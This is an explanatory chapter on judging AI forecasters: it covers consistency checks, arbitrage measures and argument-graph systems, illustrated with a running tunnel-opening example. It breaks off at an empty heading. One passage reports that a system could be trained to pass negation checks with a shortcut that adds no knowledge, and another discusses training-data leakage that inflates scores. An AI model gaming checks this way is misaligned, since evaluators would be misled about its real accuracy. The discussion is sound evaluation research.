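| Backtest | Questions, sources and a model free of later knowledge | Small leaks that still inflate the score |

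## Testing whether a set of forecasts contradicts itself

A judge can sometimes find a mistake from the forecaster's answers alone. Suppose the bus company asks how likely the Northbridge tunnel is to open to traffic by 31 December 2027, and the forecaster says 45%. A week later, with no news in between, another employee asks how likely it is *not* to open by that date, and the forecaster says 65%. The two figures add up to 110% instead of 100%, so at least one is wrong, though nobody can tell yet which.

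Even when nobody can check any single answer, a judge may be able to show that several related answers cannot all be true. Fluri and colleagues built their 2023 paper on this idea. A test for such contradictions is called a *consistency check*, and it needs questions with a known logical relation and a rule that the true answers must obey. If the answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, but answers can pass every check and still be wrong.

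The violation also gives a minimum size for the error. A 65% chance of staying shut implies a 35% chance of opening, so the forecaster has given two figures for the same event, 45% and 35%. Whatever the true chance is, at least one of them misses it by 5 percentage points or more.

### The rules

In the table, *F*(A) is the probability the forecaster gives A. The examples use the tunnel's opening and the ventilation inspection due by 30 June 2027.

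| Rule | Formula | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | *F*(A) + *F*(not A) = 1 | 45% that the tunnel opens in time, 65% that it doesn't |
| Conjunction | max(*F*(A) + *F*(B) − 1, 0) ≤ *F*(A and B) ≤ min(*F*(A), *F*(B)) | 45% for opening, 60% for passing inspection, 50% for both |
| Conditional probability | *F*(B) × *F*(A given B) = *F*(A and B) | 60% for passing, 70% for opening if it passes, 30% for both |
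| Nested deadlines | *F*(opens by the earlier date) ≤ *F*(opens by the later date) | 50% by 30 September, 45% by 31 December |

The upper limit in the conjunction rule means that adding a condition can never make an event more likely, but people often break this rule when the added detail is vivid. Another rule combines two conditional forecasts: *F*(A) = *F*(A given B) × *F*(B) + *F*(A given not B) × (1 − *F*(B)). The forecaster's earlier figures for the inspection satisfy this rule.

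The rules apply only if the questions are related in exactly the way the judge assumes. If the first tunnel question counts one-way traffic as an opening and the second doesn't, a one-way opening would make both claims true, and a total of 110% could be correct. The rules compare forecasts only with each other, so a different test is needed for argumentative coherence, which is whether a forecast agrees with the reasons its author accepts.

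### The first tests

Fluri and colleagues tried the method on chess programs, language models' forecasts and legal decisions. Rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the value of a chess position without pawns or castling. They rotated or mirrored 200,000 random positions of this kind and compared the evaluations of the program Leela Chess Zero on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In 0.6% of positions, the evaluation changed by more than 0.25. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had played it. Searching deliberately for failures found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did, so finding none on randomly chosen questions is only mildly reassuring.

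In the legal test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. For 78 of them, it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

The forecasting test covered 380 questions, each in several versions. The researchers counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which for negation means that the two answers add up to less than 80% or more than 120%. GPT-3.5 had strong violations on 52.6% of negation pairs and GPT-4 on 10.9%. On questions involving conditional probabilities, the rate was 68.6% for GPT-3.5 and still 58.8% for GPT-4. Both models are now several generations old, so these rates are out of date, but the smaller improvement on conditional probabilities suggested that harder checks would stay useful for longer.

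GPT-4's improvement on one check did not extend to others. When the researchers told it to write out the opposite question and answer both together, its strong negation violations fell to 2.9%. But its violations on reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Its conditional-probability violations also rose, to 68.6%, but that is an increase of only five question sets out of 51 and could be chance.

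### Measuring the size of a contradiction

Forecasters rarely give exactly the same figure twice, so a judge needs to distinguish a small inconsistency from a serious contradiction. One way is to calculate how much money a trader could make from the forecaster. Suppose the forecaster gives a probability of 0.45 to "opens by the date" and 0.65 to "does not open by the date", and will buy or sell tickets at those prices that pay 1 if the claim turns out true. A trader sells the forecaster one ticket on each claim and collects 1.10. Exactly one ticket will win, so the trader pays out 1.00 and keeps 0.10 whatever happens.

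A set of bets that guarantees a profit like this is a *Dutch book*. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) rely on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a trader can find a Dutch book if and only if the forecasts break the rules of probability.

If the prices never moved, the trader could repeat the bets forever, and even the smallest contradiction would be worth an infinite amount. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, avoid this by imagining a market whose prices shift as the trader bets. A trader who moves a claim's price from *F* to *p* earns ln(*p*/*F*) if the claim is true and ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *F*)) if it is false. Their *arbitrage* measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. For a claim and its negation, it equals

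−2 ln[√(*F*(A)(1 − *F*(not A))) + √((1 − *F*(A))*F*(not A))].

For the tunnel, the trader does best by moving the price of "opens" from 45% to about 39.9% and the price of "does not open" from 65% to about 60.1%. If the tunnel opens, the trader loses 0.120 on the first claim and gains 0.131 on the second. If it does not open, the trader gains 0.089 on the first and loses 0.078 on the second. The profit is about 0.0105 either way. Paleka and colleagues fail any set of forecasts that yields a profit of 0.01 or more, a threshold they chose to match forecasts of 50% for a claim and 60% for its opposite, so the tunnel pair narrowly fails.

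The logarithms make the measure stricter near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% for a claim and 1% for its negation also add up to ten points less than 100%, but they yield a profit of about 0.057, more than five times as much. That seems right, because people would plan very differently for a 1% chance than for an 11% chance.

Their other measure, which they call *frequentist*, makes an explicit allowance for noise. Imagine an ideal forecaster who simulates the world 400 times and reports how often the tunnel opened. Such a forecaster's answers to the two questions would rarely add up to exactly 100%, because each comes from a limited sample. For negation, the measure is

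|*F*(A) + *F*(not A) − 1| / √(*F*(A)(1 − *F*(A)) + *F*(not A)(1 − *F*(not A)) + 0.001),

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. A pair fails if the result exceeds 0.129, which the ideal forecaster would do only about 1% of the time. The tunnel pair scores 0.145 and fails. If the second answer had been 63%, the pair would have scored 0.115 and passed. The allowance is the researchers' assumption, however. They chose the figure of 400 simulations and did not measure how much each real forecaster's answers vary.

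Andrews and Sarkar use a simpler version of the trader's profit, with fixed prices and a total stake limited to one unit. Staking half a unit on each tunnel ticket guarantees a profit of 0.05. This equals the smallest change that would make the forecasts consistent, which is to lower both by 5 points. Their calculation covers every logical relation in a set of questions, so it can find contradictions that no single rule in the table would reveal.

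### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

To compare consistency with accuracy, Paleka and colleagues needed questions with known answers. They collected 242 from Metaculus and a similar platform, Manifold, then had a language model write 2,621 more from news articles and used 1,000 of those. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended.

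GPT-4o then wrote the related questions, including the negation of each one and combinations of pairs. To avoid combining unrelated questions, such as asking about SpaceX's value given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest, a model rated how relevant the two questions in each of 2,000 possible pairs were to each other, and the researchers kept the 200 highest-rated pairs for each check. Another model call removed sets of questions that lacked the intended logical relation. Each forecaster answered every question separately.

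The forecasters used eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and the reasoning model o1-mini. They used some of these models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Newer models have since replaced all eight. Even o1-mini failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs under both measures.

The table gives the correlation between each forecaster's inconsistency and its Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

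| Check | Platform questions, arbitrage | Platform questions, frequentist | News questions, arbitrage | News questions, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| "A or B" | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

These correlations come from at most 15 forecasters, several of which were the same model with different instructions. Even if all 15 were independent, a correlation of 0.62 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.86. The 0.92 is also the highest of 40 correlations, so it is probably partly due to luck, although the conditional-probability check did well in all four columns.

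Part of the link exists because better models do better at both tasks. For comparison, the researchers correlated Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, and got 0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The arbitrage measure was only slightly more informative about Brier scores than the MMLU error rates were.

Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger link in 15 more recent models. They asked each model for the probabilities of 14 related events about a stock's return the next day, such as whether it would fall within a certain range, and repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date. The models' rankings by consistency and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. Consistency also separated the models much more clearly. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 per unit staked, while Brier scores ranged only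 from 0.197 to 0.216.

However, some of these models' training data extended past the dates in the test. A model that has memorized an outcome gives forecasts that are accurate and free of contradictions, so leakage could account for some of the correlation.

Both studies compare forecasters with one another. Their results could help the bus company choose between two forecasters, but they don't show how far a particular forecast of 45% is from the truth.

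The way a judge asks for forecasts also strongly affects how much they contradict each other. Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant remarks to the questions they asked GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent of their models. A comment that the user's phone battery was at 70% significantly increased the contradictions, and a user's uninformed guess of 70% was among the remarks that increased them most. Random variation was not the main cause, since 95% of the model's answers were identical across five runs. When the researchers asked about all 14 events in one query, the contradictions almost disappeared.

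A forecaster who sees both tunnel questions together can answer 45% to the first and subtract to get the second, so a judge who wants a real test should ask them separately. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) asks ForecastBench questions both ways and treats consistency within a single chat as the weaker requirement.

### Correcting inconsistent forecasts

If consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, removing a forecaster's contradictions might be an easy way to improve its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tried this with a system called ArbitrageForecaster. It asks a model the original question and a related one, works out the consistent prices that the imaginary trader would choose, and reports the new price for the original question. It can then repeat the process on the adjusted forecasts.

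Four rounds of negation adjustments reduced GPT-4o mini's failure rate on the negation check from 43% to 9% of pairs. But its Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201, and its failure rate on the conjunction check rose from 20% to 65%. Adjusting for reworded questions improved the Brier score to 0.175, and adjusting with the rule that combines two conditional forecasts improved it to 0.173. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the method did not reliably improve accuracy. They estimated that using all ten checks for four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question, even with this cheap model.

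Removing a contradiction between two forecasts can make one of them worse, even when it improves the pair. The simplest correction lowers both tunnel forecasts by 5 points, to 40% and 60%. If the tunnel opens, the sum of their Brier scores falls from 0.725 to 0.720, and if it doesn't, the sum falls from 0.325 to 0.320. The pair therefore improves by 0.005 either way. But the bus company only uses the forecast that the tunnel will open. That forecast's score improves from 0.2025 to 0.16 if the tunnel stays shut and worsens from 0.3025 to 0.36 if it opens.

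Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give a similar example about an election in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. This is impossible, because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. Setting both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction, but if the true chances are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already correct and the change makes it wrong.

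They argue that readers can use the written reasons to judge which forecast to trust. Suppose, in the tunnel example, that the rationale for 45% discusses only the contractor's record, while the rationale for 65% also mentions a strike by the safety inspectors. A reader who knows about the strike has reason to move the chance of opening from 45% most of the way to 35%, not just halfway.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026, using GPT-5.1 with web search as the forecaster. Its probabilities for an event and its negation should have summed to 100%, but their mean squared error was 0.047, equivalent to missing by about 22 points. The researchers then trained a smaller language model on past outcomes to read a group of related forecasts with their reasons and revise them all. This reduced contradictions by 82% to 90%, depending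 on the kind, and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Making the smallest changes needed for consistency, without looking at the reasons, improved the score by only 2.8%.

The reasons seem to have contributed more to the gain than the consistency did. When the researchers removed the reasons from the smaller model's input, the gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. When they kept the reasons but stopped penalising contradictions in training, the gain was 9.7%, statistically indistinguishable from the full method. A version that read ten separate attempts at the same question and no related questions gained 8.9%. Averaging ten attempts gained 6.6%, which was also not significantly worse than the full method. When GPT-5.1 was told to make the forecasts consistent, it removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. The full method shows that forecasts can be made consistent without losing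 accuracy, but the consistency does not appear to have caused the gain.

### Consistent but wrong

A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks used by Paleka and colleagues, including negation and conjunction, but fails the other three. For example, if the tunnel has a 50% chance of passing inspection and a 50% chance of opening given that it passes, the chance of both must be 25%, not 50%. A forecaster can't pass this conditional probability check just by answering 50%, which may help explain why it was a better guide to accuracy than the negation check.

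A forecaster who is certain of one detailed story passes every consistency check. Someone certain that the tunnel will pass inspection in May and open on 3 November 2027 will answer 0% or 100% to every question about it, and the answers will never conflict. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is sure that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. Less extreme mistakes can be just as hard to detect. A forecaster who bases every answer on the same misleading progress report may give an event a 45% chance and its opposite 55%, and no consistency check will find the error.

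Developers can also train a system to pass the checks. A few lines of code could recognise the negation of an earlier question and return 100% minus the earlier answer, without adding any knowledge about tunnels. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained for consistency might learn to pass in this way, and suggest using a second system to look for questions on which the first is likely to contradict itself. That would make the checks harder to pass with such shortcuts, but a system could still pass them all with forecasts that are consistently too high.

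The checks are most attractive for distant events, where a judge has little else to go on. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve by or in 2028. GPT-OSS-120B contradicted itself more about distant days when Andrews and Sarkar asked it about stock returns. Its forecasts for single days two, five and ten years ahead allowed guaranteed profits of 0.007 to 0.008 per unit staked, compared with 0.002 for the next day. But researchers have measured the link between consistency and accuracy only on questions that resolved within months, so nobody yet knows whether the more consistent of two forecasters is more accurate about events ten years away.

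## Setting a forecast out as an argument

A reader has to examine a forecaster's reasons to find out that the forecaster trusted a misleading progress report, and ordinary prose often makes this difficult. The forecaster might mention that excavation of the Northbridge tunnel is finished and that comparable tunnels opened late, then give the tunnel a 45% chance of opening by 31 December 2027. A reader can check both facts but can't tell how much each one affected the forecast.

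An *argument graph* gives every reason a weight and calculates the answer from the weights by a fixed rule, so the reader can work out what the answer would be without a particular reason. But the answer is only as reliable as the weights and the rule, and both can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss.

### Claims, arguments and weights

The graph starts with a claim, here "the tunnel will open to traffic by 31 December 2027". Arrows connect each argument to the claim or to another argument, and each arrow stands for either support or attack. For example, "comparable tunnels opened late" attacks the claim. "Those tunnels were twice as long" attacks that argument and so indirectly supports the claim.

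Everything in the graph, including the claim, has a *base score* from 0 to 1, which is its weight before counting its supporters and attackers. Its *strength*, also from 0 to 1, is its weight after counting them. Such a graph is called a *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework*, or QBAF. Formally, it consists of a set of arguments, a set of attacking pairs, a set of supporting pairs, and a function that gives each argument its base score. No pair can be in both the attacking and supporting sets. Most of the systems below also require the graph to be a tree, with no loops and exactly one path from each argument to the claim.

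Researchers proposed using argument graphs for forecasting before language models could write the arguments. In *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022), people or programs debate one proposed change to the current forecast at a time and vote on the arguments. The system blocks any forecast that conflicts with the forecaster's own arguments and votes.

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, used a language model to write the arguments. Their system, an *argumentative language model* or ArgLLM, first prompts the model for one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. The model can decline if it has no convincing argument. In a deeper version, it then writes one argument for and one against each of those two, making seven items including the claim.

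Next, the model rates its confidence, from 0% to 100%, that each argument is compelling, and these ratings become the base scores. The claim's own base score is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. Finally, an ordinary program calculates the strengths and labels the claim true if its strength is above 0.5 and false otherwise. The program always gets the same result from the same graph, but the model may well write different arguments on another run.

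The rating combines whether an argument is true with how much it bears on the claim. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) describes a version that separates the two, with a base score for the argument and a weight for the arrow. If the ministry has confirmed that excavation is finished, the argument would merit a score of 1, but the arrow would get only 0.6 because much of the work comes after excavation. The program multiplies the two numbers, so the argument still contributes 0.6. But a reader who thinks 0.6 is too high can now see that the dispute is about relevance rather than the facts.

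### From weights to an answer

ArgLLMs usually calculate strengths with a rule called DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It combines all the supporters into one number and all the attackers into another. The claim's strength then moves towards 1 if the supporters' number is higher, or towards 0 if the attackers' is, and the gap between the two numbers determines how far it moves.

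To combine arguments with strengths *v*₁ to *vₙ* on one side, the rule uses

*v* = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)…(1 − *vₙ*),

or zero if that side has no arguments. Write *vₛ* for the combined support, *vₐ* for the combined attack and *τ* for the claim's base score. The claim's strength *σ* is then

*σ* = *τ* − *τ*(*vₐ* − *vₛ*) if the attack is at least as strong as the support, and

*σ* = *τ* + (1 − *τ*)(*vₛ* − *vₐ*) if the support is stronger.

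Suppose the tunnel claim starts at 0.5, its supporting argument, "excavation is finished", has a base score of 0.6, and its attacking argument, "comparable tunnels opened late", has a base score of 0.7. Each side has only one argument, so no scores need combining. The attack is stronger by 0.1, so the claim's strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. An ArgLLM would report the claim as false, but it would do the same if the strength were 0.05, so the verdict leaves out information the bus company needs.

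In a deeper graph, the program starts with the arguments farthest from the claim. If "those tunnels were twice as long" has a base score of 0.5, it reduces the strength of the argument about comparable tunnels from 0.7 to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Support for the claim is now 0.25 stronger than the attack, so the claim's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625.

### When one reason counts twice

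In the earlier graph with one argument on each side, the model might add a second supporter, "the digging is complete", also with a base score of 0.6. This only repeats that excavation is finished, but it raises the combined support to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, which is 0.14 more than the attack. The claim's strength then rises from 0.45 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.57, and the verdict changes from false to true.

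The formula for combining arguments is the one that gives the chance that at least one of several independent events happens, so a reworded argument adds support as if it were unrelated to the original. Whoever builds the graph therefore has to merge arguments that make the same point before calculating the result. Language models produce many rewordings, particularly when several models generate arguments about one claim.

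The duplicate also shows that a strength is not a calibrated probability. A well-founded probability would not move from 45% to 57% because someone restated a sentence. Even without duplicates, the strengths are calculated by convention. With the attacker alone, the claim's strength would be 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.15. The 0.7 is a model's confidence in an argument, so the result doesn't imply that 15% of such tunnels open on time.

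Another common rule, the *quadratic energy model*, adds up the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers' to get *E*. The claim's strength then moves towards 1 if *E* is positive, or towards 0 if it is negative, by a fraction *E*²/(1 + *E*²) of the remaining distance. For the original tunnel graph, *E* is −0.1 and the strength is about 0.495, compared with 0.45 under DF-QuAD. With the duplicate, *E* is 0.5 and the strength is 0.60, compared with 0.57. Freedman and colleagues tested both rules and got closely matching accuracy, with DF-QuAD slightly ahead. The choice of rule therefore made little difference to the accuracy of their true-or-false verdicts, but this gives no reason to prefer 0.45 to 0.495 as the chance that the tunnel opens.

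DF-QuAD also barely distinguishes between the two sides when each has several good arguments. Suppose the tunnel claim had five unrelated supporters at 0.6 and five unrelated attackers at 0.7. The case against it should be stronger than with one of each. But the combined support would be about 0.990 and the combined attack about 0.998, so the claim would end up at 0.496, almost exactly where it started.

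### How accurate ArgLLMs are

Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLMs on claims with known answers, not on forecasts. They turned questions from three existing tests into statements and used 500 from each, half of them true. The resulting sets are TruthfulClaim, which covers common misconceptions; StrategyClaim, whose claims take several steps of reasoning to judge; and MedClaim, which comes from medical licensing exams. They compared ArgLLMs with three other methods: asking the model directly for a verdict, asking how confident it is that the claim is true, and *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering.

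The table gives the average accuracy of the seven models, including Mistral, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, that were tested on all three sets. The ArgLLM columns are for one supporter and one attacker.

| Claims | Direct answer | Stated confidence | Chain of thought | ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5 | ArgLLM, claim starts at model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim | 72% | 72% | 74% | 67% | 74% |
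| StrategyClaim | 66% | 65% | 68% | 60% | 66% |
| MedClaim | 60% | 59% | 62% | 55% | 58% |

ArgLLMs were about as accurate as the alternatives when the claim's starting score was the model's own estimate, although chain of thought was slightly better on average. They were clearly worse when the claim started at a neutral 0.5. With one argument on each side and a neutral start, the verdict depends only on which argument got the higher base score, and these models evidently weren't very good at that comparison.

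The arguments seem to have improved accuracy very little. ArgLLMs that started from the model's estimate scored within about one point of the stated-confidence method, which uses such an estimate and no arguments. If the model starts a claim at 0.8, the attacker's base score has to exceed the supporter's by at least 0.375 to bring the claim down to 0.5, so the initial estimate probably decided the verdict in most cases. The method can also count evidence twice. If the model's estimate for the tunnel already reflects how often such projects run late, adding the attacker counts that record again.

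Freedman and colleagues claim that ArgLLMs explain their answers better, not that they are more accurate. Chain-of-thought reasoning may have little to do with how the model reached its answer, whereas an ArgLLM's verdict is calculated from arguments and scores that a reader can see and dispute. This seems fair as a description of the final step. But when the statement being judged starts with the model's own estimate as its score, the graph doesn't explain that estimate, which may largely determine the verdict.

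The results also depended heavily on how the requests for arguments and scores were worded. In a trial on 200 TruthfulClaim statements, the accuracy of one model, Mixtral, ranged from 56% to 77% across different wordings. The trial used one argument on each side and a neutral starting point. For both the ArgLLMs and the alternatives, the researchers chose the wordings that did best on average in such trials.

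Direct prompting is still more accurate than ArgLLMs with newer models. Han and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to predict the outcomes of debates, including online debates and US Supreme Court cases, from their transcripts. Across six datasets, direct prompting was right 74.4% of the time, while an ArgLLM was right 65.7% of the time with one layer of arguments and 64.6% with two.

The researchers' own variant was right 78.4% of the time. It writes arguments from the viewpoint of each person who actually spoke, and it takes the claim's starting score from a separate *decision model*, which rates fixed answer options instead of writing text. The decision model alone was right 77.0% of the time, so the arguments added 1.4 percentage points. Accuracy fell when the researchers set the starting score to 0.5 instead.

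One possible remedy is to train models to argue and to score arguments. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, reward the model for arguments that lead DF-QuAD to the right verdict, and adjust the base scores in the same way. They also allow the verdict "uncertain" when a claim's strength falls in a middle range. If that range ran from 0.4 to 0.6, the tunnel claim would be uncertain with or without the duplicate, which seems to describe the evidence better than "true" or "false". On two datasets, the method beat other argument-based systems and was competitive with asking for a verdict directly.

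An optional part of the training penalises a model for giving different scores to paraphrases of the same argument. This makes the scores more dependable but doesn't solve the duplicate problem. Even if a model gave "excavation is finished" and "the digging is complete" the same score, 0.6, DF-QuAD would still count both.

### Combining several agents

A single model may leave out important arguments, and an ArgLLM that relies on its training has no information about recent events. Gorur and colleagues designed their forecasting system to deal with both problems by merging graphs from several agents.

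They tried three kinds of agent. An ordinary ArgLLM agent writes arguments from what its model learned in training. A *retrieval-augmented* ArgLLM agent first gets summaries of relevant news articles and uses them to write its arguments. A *relation-based argument mining* agent treats each news summary as an argument, instead of writing its own, and classifies it as supporting the claim, attacking the claim or doing neither.

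For each claim, the system retrieved the five most relevant news summaries from either the *New York Times* or the *Guardian*. It accepted only articles published before the question's closing date, which may not have been strict enough. If the tunnel opened on 3 November 2027 and the question stayed open until 31 December, an article reporting the opening would pass the filter.

To merge the graphs, a program starts at the claim and works outwards one layer at a time. It puts two arguments in the same cluster if they both support or both attack the same thing and are similar enough in meaning. To measure similarity, a language tool converts each argument into a list of numbers, and the program compares the lists. The researchers set the threshold for similarity at 0.5 because it had worked best in early trials. Each cluster then counts as one argument, whose base score is either the average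 or the maximum of its members' base scores.

Suppose one agent gives "excavation is finished" 0.6 and another gives "the digging is complete" 0.8, while the attacking argument stays at 0.7. If the program leaves them separate, the combined support is 0.92 and the claim's strength is 0.61. If it merges them and averages their scores, the support is 0.7, the two sides balance, and the claim stays at 0.5. If it merges them and takes the higher score, the support is 0.8 and the claim's strength is 0.55. So even after the program removes the duplicate, the choice between average and maximum can change the verdict.

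Similar wording is also an imperfect sign that two arguments rest on the same evidence. "Excavation is finished" and "the boring machines have left the site" might fall below the threshold for merging, although the second adds little evidence to the first. "A comparable tunnel in Norway opened late" and "a comparable tunnel in Italy opened late" might be merged, although they report two different delays. If two dissimilar arguments come from the same misleading progress report, comparing their wording won't reveal their shared source.

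Gorur and colleagues tested the system on 2,923 claims from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and 388 from Metaculus. They used six models: Mixtral, Mistral, Gemma, Gemma 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini. All six are now old, but they chose them because the models' training data ended before the events the claims were about. The table shows how news affected single agents with one supporter and one attacker, averaged over the six models.

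| Questions | Claim starts at | No news | *New York Times* | *Guardian* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open | 0.5 | 72.7% | 70.5% | 71.2% |
| Good Judgment Open | Model's estimate | 69.8% | 65.8% | 71.5% |
| Metaculus | 0.5 | 72.2% | 78.5% | 77.8% |
| Metaculus | Model's estimate | 70.3% | 76.7% | 75.3% |

News helped on the Metaculus questions. Mistral improved most, from 61% to 79% with either newspaper when the claim started at 0.5. The effect on Good Judgment Open was mixed, and Llama 3 fell from 75% to 44% with *New York Times* articles when it started from its own estimate. In most of these tests, unlike those on known facts, starting from the model's estimate was no better on average than starting from 0.5. That makes sense if a model's initial estimate is less useful when it could not have learned the answer.

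The agents that used news summaries directly as arguments did badly on Good Judgment Open, at 29% to 49% accuracy. The researchers suspect that the summaries got very low base scores because they don't read like arguments. These agents did better on Metaculus, at 63% to 79%, but the researchers left them out of the combinations.

Combining agents sometimes produced a better forecaster than either agent alone and sometimes a much worse one. These examples pair Llama 3 with another model, both without news.

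| Partner and test | Partner alone | Llama 3 alone | Merged, average | Merged, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Good Judgment Open, one layer, model's estimate | 57% | 75% | 76% | 78% |
| Mistral, Metaculus, two layers, model's estimate | 67% | 65% | 74% | 74% |
| Gemma, Metaculus, one layer, start at 0.5 | 76% | 81% | 68% | 76% |
| Gemma 2, Good Judgment Open, two layers, start at 0.5 | 79% | 63% | 50% | 50% |

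Gorur and colleagues think pairs do well when the partners bring different arguments, and that a strong agent gains little from a partner that repeats its points. Pairs that used different newspapers often improved with one layer of arguments but often got worse with two, probably because the second layer contained irrelevant arguments. Across all the experiments, averaging base scores usually worked better than taking the maximum, though not for Llama 3's one-layer pairs on Good Judgment Open.

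Groups of three agents, one ordinary ArgLLM agent and one for each newspaper, produced the most consistent gains. Such a group didn't always beat its best member, but it was clearly better than the other two. This is useful because a judge choosing a forecaster for the tunnel question wouldn't know in advance which of the three was best.

These accuracy figures call for some caution. A score near 80% is impressive only if well under 80% of the claims were false, because a forecaster could get the same score by calling every claim false if 80% of them were. Freedman and colleagues avoided this problem by using equal numbers of true and false claims. The tables that report these accuracy figures also have no results for simply asking the model to forecast, so they can't show whether arguing helped. The tables are also inconsistent in places. One lists 78% accuracy on Metaculus for Llama 3 with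 *New York Times* articles, while the other lists 68% for the same agent.

The figures also measure only which side of 0.5 each forecast fell on. The experiments are therefore evidence that news and a third agent can improve yes-or-no forecasts from small models, but they don't show that a strength of 0.45 corresponds to a 45% chance.

### Other ways to score and merge arguments

In an ArgLLM, the model rates each argument separately, so a 0.6 for one argument may not mean the same as a 0.6 for another. *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a tournament in which a judge model compares every supporter with every attacker and picks the more persuasive one. The results are turned into ratings with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard method for converting wins and losses into ratings. In this model, an argument with rating *θₐ* beats one with rating *θ_b* with probability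 *θₐ*/(*θₐ* + *θ_b*). Each argument's new base score is the average of its rating and its old score, and a rule much like DF-QuAD then combines the base scores.

This can change the answer a great deal. The tunnel graph has one supporter and one attacker, so there is only one comparison. If the judge prefers the attacker, the paper's formulas give the attacker a rating of 1 and the supporter a rating of 0. The attacker's score then rises from 0.7 to 0.85, the supporter's falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the claim's falls from 0.45 to 0.225. Wadhwa and colleagues found that the tournament generally pushed strengths further from 0.5. They describe the results as more decisive and better calibrated, but moving strengths away from 0.5 does not by itself improve calibration.

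ART was usually more accurate than an ArgLLM on the same three kinds of claim. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the arguments for StrategyClaim and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B judged them, ART scored 71.4% and the ArgLLM 64.4%. But Llama 3.3 70B scored 81.0% when the researchers asked it for the answer directly, and on all three datasets this direct approach was more accurate than every version of ART. Anyone who can run the larger model would therefore use ART only for the explanation.

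*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) changes which models write the arguments and which score them. Three small models each write up to three arguments about the claim, choosing whether to support or attack it. The system merges their graphs, and GPT-4o mini, which wrote none of the arguments, scores each argument for relevance, factual accuracy and clarity. Using a separate scorer should reduce any tendency of models to favour their own arguments.

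MArgE's best versions scored 83.7% on TruthfulClaim, 80.4% on StrategyClaim and 73.3% on MedClaim, compared with 80.2%, 79.4% and 76.0% for GPT-4o mini alone. The arguments therefore raised accuracy on the first two datasets but lowered it on the medical one, where the small models may have lacked specialist knowledge. As with ArgLLMs, the claim's starting score mattered most. Having GPT-4o mini set that score, instead of fixing it at 0.5, raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 points. Adding a second layer of arguments changed accuracy by only about one point either way and gave GPT-4o mini roughly three times as much text to process.

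Merging similar arguments lowered MArgE's accuracy by an average of 0.8 points compared with keeping them all, although the tunnel example suggests that merging is essential. One possible reason is that merging discards information. If three models independently produce the same argument, that may be weak evidence that it is a good one. Duplicates can also appear on both sides and partly cancel out.

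Accuracy is also a poor measure of the damage that duplicates do. Suppose GPT-4o mini had started the tunnel claim at 0.8. Its strength would be 0.72 with the original two arguments and about 0.83 with the duplicate added. The verdict would be "true" in both cases, so accuracy wouldn't change. But if the strength were treated as a forecast and the tunnel failed to open on time, the Brier score would be 0.69 with the duplicate and 0.52 without it.

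## Checking that the number follows from the reasons

Suppose a forecaster writes that excavation of the Northbridge tunnel is finished, the ventilation has passed inspection and the contractor has hired extra crews, then gives the tunnel a 20% chance of opening by 31 December 2027. The reasons may all be true, but they seem to support a much higher number. Now suppose the forecaster gives 80%, which fits the reasons, but copied that figure from a betting market and thought of the reasons afterwards. The bus company would be right to distrust both rationales.

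Reading the rationale can reveal the 20% problem but not the copying, because an honest forecaster might have written the same rationale.

### Whether the forecast agrees with its reasons

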